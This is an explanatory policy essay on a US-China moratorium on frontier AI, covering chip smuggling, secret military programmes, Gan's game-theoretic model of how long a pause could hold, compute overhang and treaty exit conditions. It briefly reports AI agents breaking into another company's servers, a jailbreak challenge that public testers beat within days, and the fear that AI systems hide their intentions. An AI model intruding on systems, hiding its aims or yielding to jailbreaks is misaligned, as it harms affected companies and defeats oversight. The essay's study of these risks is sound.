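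Export controls are a better guide to a moratorium in the United States alone than to a treaty enforced by both the United States and China. Epoch AI notes that China has not made it illegal to resell the restricted chips. Under a joint treaty, countries outside it would have to find chips that neither government wanted to sell them.

Some supporters of a ban think few countries would want to try. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that if most of the world understood superintelligence to be suicidal, rogue states would have much less reason to build it, since "They don't want to die either". This depends on leaders believing that the danger is close to certain. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles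 than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Bostrom gives an idea of how large the gamble could be. If an average person has 40 years left and safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy whenever the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Few rulers would do this sum, but an ageing one could believe the warnings and still order a secret project.

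### Secret and exempt military programmes

A state can give a secret programme money, chips and protection from prosecution, so most of what deters a company or an academic does not deter such a programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how large such a project can become. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins. They may also refuse to let anyone track the chips already in their military data centres, and their rivals might then start their own secret programmes as insurance.

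An exemption for the armed forces would make matters worse, because military projects would then be legal. Researchers could move to them openly from the companies that had to stop, and inspectors would have no violation to find. The moratorium would have moved the work to the military, where it would be publicly funded and receive the least outside scrutiny.

A secret programme's main weakness is its need for researchers. Few people can advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. This obstacle is already shrinking. If a programme could steal a model capable of AI research, it could use copies of that model as capable researchers from the first day. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable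 drive. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model.

The argument that a moratorium would drive research underground is most convincing for military research, where the type of moratorium also matters most. Bostrom thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid the shift to the military that a national halt with a military exemption would encourage.

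### Laboratories that keep working but stop publishing

Much frontier work is already unpublished, and a moratorium could not drive underground the methods that companies keep to themselves. Nobody appears to have measured how much is unpublished, but OpenAI trains some models only for internal use, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment. Scher suggests that if companies neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders can learn only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

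Outsiders would still learn less about a known laboratory's research if it continued in secret. METR could examine research at Anthropic because the company gave it access, and other developers could learn from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident. A laboratory that was breaking the law could not bring in outside experts to evaluate its research and check its safety work, or publish an account like OpenAI's, without admitting the violation. If its agents broke into another company's servers, it would have a strong reason to say nothing, even to the victim.

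A laboratory secretly breaking a moratorium would have trouble making money from its research. Selling a strikingly better model would reveal the offence, and investors would be paying for a product the laboratory could not release. It would also have hundreds or thousands of employees, many of them worried about AI, and any of them could report it.

Legal suppliers' reaction to the November export rule suggests that large companies take such risks seriously. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), Nvidia stopped sending AI servers to those countries while it and its partners worked out how to comply. But a company cannot always control what its employees do. Epoch AI describes an American indictment that accuses several employees of Supermicro, a large server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips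 to a front company that sent servers on to China.

Laboratories are more likely to shift to research that remains legal, as Genentech did when it built a synthetic gene to avoid the recombinant DNA rules. A team that can no longer train larger models might work on running existing models more cheaply, or on software that lets those models carry out longer tasks. This also displaces research, but officials can still see the work and amend the rule if it turns out to be dangerous.

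Safety research is harder to protect. Belrose pointed out that training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and more useful, and concluded that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable. A strict rule would therefore stop some valuable safety work, while a loose one would let laboratories continue capabilities research by calling it safety research. Barnett would limit the restrictions to research that makes AI more capable in general. That would help, but many useful experiments would be borderline cases.

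### Small independent groups

People can get chips without the backing of a government or a large company. Epoch AI's evidence on smuggling includes the case of a student who handled six. In 2024 reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China. Many sold dozens a month, and one vendor described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. A treaty would make such sales a crime, so the market would be smaller and sellers more cautious. But eight H100s would still be enough to run about half the kinds of experiment behind recent improvements in training.

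Underground groups would have no legal customers and few investors, and they could not share their results safely. If ten groups each find one useful improvement a year, each has ten to build on when they all publish, but only one when they all keep their findings secret. Some supporters of a moratorium would therefore welcome AI research going underground, since they think the main danger comes from thousands of researchers who can talk to one another. Their argument applies to scattered groups but not to a state, which can bring its best researchers together in one building and steal ideas from abroad.

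Small groups become more dangerous as methods improve, because they need less compute to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Those rates come from a period when thousands of people worked openly with plenty of chips, so a halt should lower them, but improvements already made would remain available to anyone who knew them.

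A halt on training that leaves existing models in use would send fewer chips to the black market than a complete shutdown, because owners could still earn money from most of their chips in legal data centres. A complete shutdown would leave them with millions of idle chips, some of which would be sold illegally.

### How much work would continue

Scher gives the only figure for the overall effect. He expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1 to 10 per cent of its former level under an agreement like MIRI's. He argues that the research would become illegal and probably shameful, that people who did it could go to prison, and that investors would withdraw their money.

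These are good reasons to expect a large fall, but they don't support any particular number. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He did not derive it from a model or survey, and the only research he cites for this part of the argument is on deterrence in general. He does not specify whether "effort" means people, money, compute or some mixture, which matters because AI systems could continue doing research after most human researchers had stopped. He also works for an institute that wants the halt. The chips smuggled into China amount to about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which is within his range, but this does not confirm his estimate, because export controls and a criminal ban give people different reasons to comply.

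A simple calculation shows what the estimate would mean if it were right. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the effort continues, and that each unit of it is *m* times as dangerous as before because the people involved take fewer precautions. The yearly risk is then *f* × *m* times what it was, so it rises only if

*f* × *m* > 1

If 5 per cent of the effort continues, the remaining work would have to be more than 20 times as dangerous per unit of effort for the yearly risk to rise. The last column of the table assumes that progress is proportional to effort.

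| Effort that continues | Yearly risk rises if the work is more than | Time to reach a capability that was two years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 times as dangerous | 20 years |
| 5 per cent | 20 times as dangerous | 40 years |
| 1 per cent | 100 times as dangerous | 200 years |

There may be a limit to how much more dangerous secret AI development could be than open development. If open development already carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, secret development could be at most ten times as dangerous, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. A moratorium that left only 5 per cent of the effort would then reduce the yearly risk, however reckless the remaining researchers were.

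But yearly risk may be the wrong measure. Binder uses the term "transition risk" for a one-off danger that comes with a particular step, such as building superintelligence. Suppose open laboratories would take that step in two years with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, an average of 5 per cent a year. A secret project with 5 per cent of the effort is five times as dangerous. It takes 40 years and has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, an average of 1.25 per cent a year. The yearly risk has fallen to a quarter, while the risk of taking the step has risen fivefold. In general, the secret work faces *f* × *m* times the yearly risk for 1/*f* times as long, so the fraction cancels out:

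(*f* × *m*) × (1 / *f*) = *m*

If a secret project is still the first to take the dangerous step, slowing it down does not make that step any safer. The delay helps only if governments use the time to find violators or make AI safer. If the project would need forty years under a halt, inspectors who found it after ten would catch it a quarter of the way there. If the halt instead ended after ten years, careful developers could resume with better safety methods and take the step well before the secret project did. If governments neither find violators nor make AI safer, a moratorium can increase the risk.

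The assumption about speed also matters. If a tenfold cut in compute slowed progress only about sixfold, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a project with 5 per cent of the compute would advance at about a tenth of the former speed. It would need 20 years instead of 40, and the yearly risk would rise if the work were more than about ten times as dangerous. But if the remaining 5 per cent were spread over many groups that shared nothing, each would be much further from the goal than in the worst case, where one state holds most of that compute.

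### Which moratoria would displace the most work

A moratorium in one country would displace the most work, since companies and researchers could continue legally by moving or by renting chips abroad. Belrose's argument is strongest against this design, and for most of it she assumed that the pause would not be international. If the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI companies, stopped together, researchers in one could no longer continue their work by moving to the other.

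Researchers are more likely to wait out a short moratorium than a long one. The molecular biologists who paused work in 1974 had to wait only a few months for a conference. A researcher who expects an AI halt to last for decades has a much stronger reason to emigrate or join a secret project, and a government has more time to benefit from one. An open-ended halt therefore needs stronger enforcement than a short one with the same rules. Bostrom suggests a modest alternative in which the United States and China, if they are equally advanced when dangerous systems are about to appear, suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. He is also fairly favourable to a surgical pause by a leading company, but leading companies are now only a few months ahead.

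A military exemption is the easiest of these mistakes to recognise but perhaps the hardest to avoid, because each government would want one for itself. Without an exemption, a general who wanted a secret project would at least have to break the law and risk being exposed by the people who worked on it.

Rules that cover harmless work turn people who would otherwise accept the moratorium into violators. A chemist who trains a small model to predict how molecules fold doesn't want to build superintelligence, but might break a rule that seemed pointless. Dangerous projects would then be harder to find among the many harmless offenders. This is a drawback of a low limit on compute, though MIRI's exceptions for uses such as medicine would reduce it. A higher limit would affect fewer people, but it would also let a secret group legally test its ideas at a larger scale.

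## How long a pause could last and how it would end

A country that pauses frontier development alone can wait only until its nearest follower catches up. If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips probably keep growing, so a secret programme begun in the third year would move faster than one begun in the first week. This growth limits how long an agreement between the two countries can last.

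### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures end in December 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. According to NDTV, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

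If Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, they may need more or less than seven months to catch up once American development stops. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Only the homegrown part would keep growing during an American pause.

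Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, so something other than compute must be keeping Chinese models close. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (2026) reports that analysts think this is only part of the explanation. The other part is that Chinese laboratories have become more efficient. Nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

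### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The most detailed calculation of how long a pause could hold comes from Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers this distance in 18 months. The follower makes progress in two ways:

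follower's speed = own research + diffusion from the leader

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*) + *δ* × (*F* − *B*)

Here *F* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's. The follower's own research starts at speed *a* and accelerates for two reasons. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so *e*^(*γt*) doubles once a year. Better AI also helps with research, so *φ* rises from 1 at the bottom of the scale to 10 at the top. Diffusion, which is everything the follower learns from the leader, closes a share *δ* (about 10.6 per cent) of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes.

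Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its lead would suggest. If the follower's own research went at a constant speed, and diffusion initially contributed *u* times as much as that research, then

time to catch up / lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

With *u* = 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, and the follower needs six months.

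Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project as given, then worked backwards to find how much diffusion they imply. In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If Chinese laboratories rely less than that on American work, they would catch up with a halted leader sooner.

### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

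Suppose both countries now pause, and the follower later resumes in secret. Its gap to the leader is the same as on the first day of the pause, but it has more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at once and 5.74 months if it resumed after two years of compliance. The leader's time to respond is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

Gan treats the agreement as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances while the other waits scores 3.2, and the one that waits scores 0.6. If monitoring exposes the secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both fall back to 1.0. Let *p* be the chance of exposure in time. Cheating does not pay if

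*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, so *p* ≥ 0.32

About a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter governments from cheating. This is weak protection, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

If monitors would discover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). To reach 0.32, they need

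*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That limits *m* to 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months long.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Worth its cost? |
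|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Cheaper monitoring helps because governments can buy more of it. Joint safety research helps by making a pause that both countries keep safer, provided they do the same amount of research and can verify this. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third, which raises the score for cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country will pay more to prevent it. The next table shows how these and other changes move the date.

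| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

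In the example, Gan's pause is planned to last 36 months. The limit is month 31.8, because from then on the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

### How far to trust the date

All of these numbers describe a scenario. Gan acknowledges that "no evidence guides" the values placed on survival and on control of AI, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The date depends heavily on such choices. In the game between governments, Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race, while the simulation of AI development gives 2.3 and 80 per cent. When Gan uses the simulation's figures in the game, cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

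Some of Gan's inputs can be compared with real data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. On Gan's assumptions, a seventh of the leader's compute could let China do research at 37 per cent of the leader's speed, compared with 13 per cent for the follower in the main example. When Gan set the follower's speed at 27 and 42 per cent, cooperation stopped being worthwhile at month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively. The comparison is rough, since Chinese companies do not pool their chips or use them all for research, but it suggests that the main example's month 18.9 is optimistic. The growth of compute suggests the opposite, since Bogaart and colleagues find that additions to capacity double every nine months, whereas Gan assumes that the whole stock doubles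 every six.

Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it to disable its rival.

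The more dependable result is that the time to respond to a secret advance shrinks as long as compute grows, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. An agreement that needs to detect cheating within a year at the start may, two years later, need to detect it within six months.

### The five-year pause in Plan A

Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's main example, cooperation would stop being worthwhile in the second year. Planning for a longer pause does not help by itself. When Gan tried a 72-month pause combined with slower AI progress, the point at which cooperation stopped being worthwhile moved only to month 19.1.

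The example does not fit Plan A closely, however. Gan's pause begins at the bottom of the capability scale, while Plan A's begins near the top, where research goes ten times as fast with the same compute. Plan A would also raise both countries' ceilings together in the years before the pause, so they would enter it as near equals. Both differences would shorten the time to respond. But Plan A would also put the supply of new chips under joint control. In Gan's model, the window stops shrinking if compute stops growing, so a freeze on new chips could matter more than any improvement in inspection.

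The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic, estimating that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower does research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, yet it catches up in a year. The estimates differ partly because Gan's follower keeps learning from the leader and only has to catch up, while the AI Futures Project assumes that better algorithms do not leak and estimates when the advantage would become decisive. Plan A would make leaks harder to prevent, because it would open research to both sides so that each can check the other.

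### What happens when training resumes

Growing compute also makes it risky to end a pause that everyone has kept, because the compute overhang allows a sudden jump in capability. Under Gan's assumptions, the stock of compute doubles six times over a 36-month pause and becomes 64 times as large, which makes research eight times as fast. The leader then needs only 3.6 months for progress that would otherwise have taken 18. By the same calculation, a five-year pause would shorten this to about one month. Researchers would have almost no time to study each system before a much stronger one replaced it, and a government that foresaw this might be afraid to end the pause.

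The obvious response is to limit chip production. Compute grows during a pause only if people keep buying chips, and many buyers would lose interest if they could not train new models. Gan treats compute growth as fixed but accepts that a slowdown could change it. At Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, the stock would grow 16-fold in three years instead of 64-fold, and a production limit could slow that growth much further. Such a limit would be unpopular because the same chips run the models people already use every day. Scrapping most chips would create another problem, because any hidden cluster would then be a larger share of the remaining compute.

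Governments can also end a pause gradually. Finke proposes to raise the ceiling on training compute in steps, each tied to a condition. If each step allowed four times as much compute, moving from MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁶ would take four steps, and researchers could examine the new models after each. The inspections and the agreement between governments would have to continue throughout. Anyone who expected to win the race would press for the next step early. The steps would have to be smaller if algorithms had improved during the pause, because the same increase in compute would then produce a larger gain in capability.

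Supporters' third reply is that the jump would be less dangerous because researchers would know more about safety. In Gan's model, one year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64 per cent. The total risk of catastrophe in the model is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 27 per cent with a joint pause of 12 months, 7 per cent with 24 months and 2.3 per cent with 36 months, even though each pause is followed by faster progress.

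These figures depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that whichever country reaches the top of the scale first can somehow end the danger from the other. If it cannot, a race carries a 99 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 24-month pause reduces that only to 79 per cent. The second is that lessons from the paused systems apply fully to much stronger ones. Amodei doubted that this was true of the models of 2023. It is a more reasonable assumption for a pause that starts when AI can already do most engineering, but nobody has tested it.

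### Conditions for ending a halt

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause once it has succeeded. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the real danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy and the least to precedent. The table shows each condition's grades on the first three criteria and one of its weaknesses.

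| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for governments | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | The halt may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute that the withdrawal is legitimate |
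| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could cause incidents to prolong the halt |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | It needs unprecedented cooperation |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody agrees on how to measure it |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | The parties may never agree on them |

Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions for ending the halt proposed in their draft: an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. They think the halt might last decades.

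Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but the most concrete test of it that Finke describes gave a misleading first result. Developers paid people to look for prompts that would make a protected AI system give harmful answers. After 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for resuming, a system that outsiders were about to defeat would have met it. A council of experts could use broader judgement, but governments might resist handing the decision to people who weigh unemployment, war and extinction differently.

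Finke recommends a halt of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about as long to build as this notice period, so the parties would have time to respond if an outsider acquired enough chips to compete.

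This is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows what the conditions should be. Its weak point is that an extension in the fifth year needs agreement, so a deadlock would end the halt even though governments had failed to establish that resuming was safe. Gan's calculations also suggest that the parties should review their inspections long before then, and either tighten them as compute grows or schedule an earlier restart.

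### Lifted quickly or made permanent

A participant in the 2023 online debate about pausing AI argued that a moratorium on technology either becomes an indefinite ban or is soon lifted by governments or scientists. The examples of moratoria soon lifted were the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 American pause on funding for virus research and a partial halt to consumer genetic screening in 2013. The examples of indefinite bans were the 1958 nuclear test moratorium and the restrictions on human cloning and germline editing.

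The list does not divide that neatly. The recombinant DNA pause fits well, but officials took more than three years to lift the pause on virus funding and later brought back something close to a ban. The halt to genetic screening was an order from the US Food and Drug Administration to one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports that the agency had not authorised. The agency authorised the first of these reports in 2015, so this pause ended when the company met a condition.

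The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 ended in a third way. It collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the treaty of 1963 was a new and narrower agreement. Gan's model describes collapse, which is a serious possibility for any pause between rival governments. The Washington Naval Treaty ended after Japan gave notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

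Germline editing best supports the argument that temporary pauses tend to last longer than first planned, because scientists once asked for a moratorium of about five years and now ask for ten. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to close for three months, but never reopened them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

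In the moratoria that ended well, people could show that the work was safe enough, or could at least write rules for doing it safely. Uneventful experiments reassured the NIH about gene splicing, and 23andMe could submit evidence about one test at a time. It is much harder to prove that an AI system is safe if the main fear is that it would hide its intentions. The debater expected that no developer could prove this within six months, and perhaps not within decades. The same debater put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10 and 50 per cent. That estimate is a personal guess, but the reasoning is sound. A halt that lasts until somebody proves AI safe would probably last a very long time.

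The benefits of extra time would shrink as researchers ran out of useful work on the paused systems, while the harms would grow. People would go without medicines and wealth that better AI might have brought, and enforcement would become more intrusive because cheaper chips and better algorithms would let smaller and smaller groups break the rules. The debater thought a halt of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state.

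### Restarting too late or too early

Some people fear that a pause would become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Investors would move their money elsewhere, researchers would change careers and chip factories would switch to other products. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's latest AI Index, puts AI investment at $581.7 billion. After five years, a government that wanted to resume might find that the industry no longer existed in the same form. American nuclear power is a cautionary example, since its capacity has hardly grown since 1990 even though it has stayed legal.

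This fear is strongest for a complete shutdown. If companies could keep selling access to existing models, as MIRI's draft allows, they would still have revenue, data centres and engineers. Investors would have good reason to return if governments declared that a far more capable and profitable kind of AI was now safe to build. The fear also conflicts with the worry about compute overhang. If investment dried up, few new chips would accumulate and the restart would be slow, whereas the continued investment that could make a restart explosive would also keep the industry alive. A pause could cause some of each problem, but not the worst of both.

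The opposite fear is that governments would restart too soon. A fixed end date lets companies prepare for the restart and concentrates lobbying on a single vote. Finke expects developers who are confident that the pause will lapse to spend its last months preparing to expand, which would also make the limits harder to enforce. A false alarm could end a pause even earlier. In Gan's game, a country restarts its own programme when it discovers the other cheating, and it is never mistaken. In reality, an innocent country's unexplained data centre might provoke the same response, and two governments that both wanted the pause would be racing again.

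The rule for what happens when the parties disagree determines which of these risks is greater. Under Finke's plan, the halt ends unless the parties agree to extend it, while under MIRI's draft it continues indefinitely, with a review every three years. People who think AI will probably turn out well have reason to prefer Finke's rule, and people who expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone have reason to prefer MIRI's.
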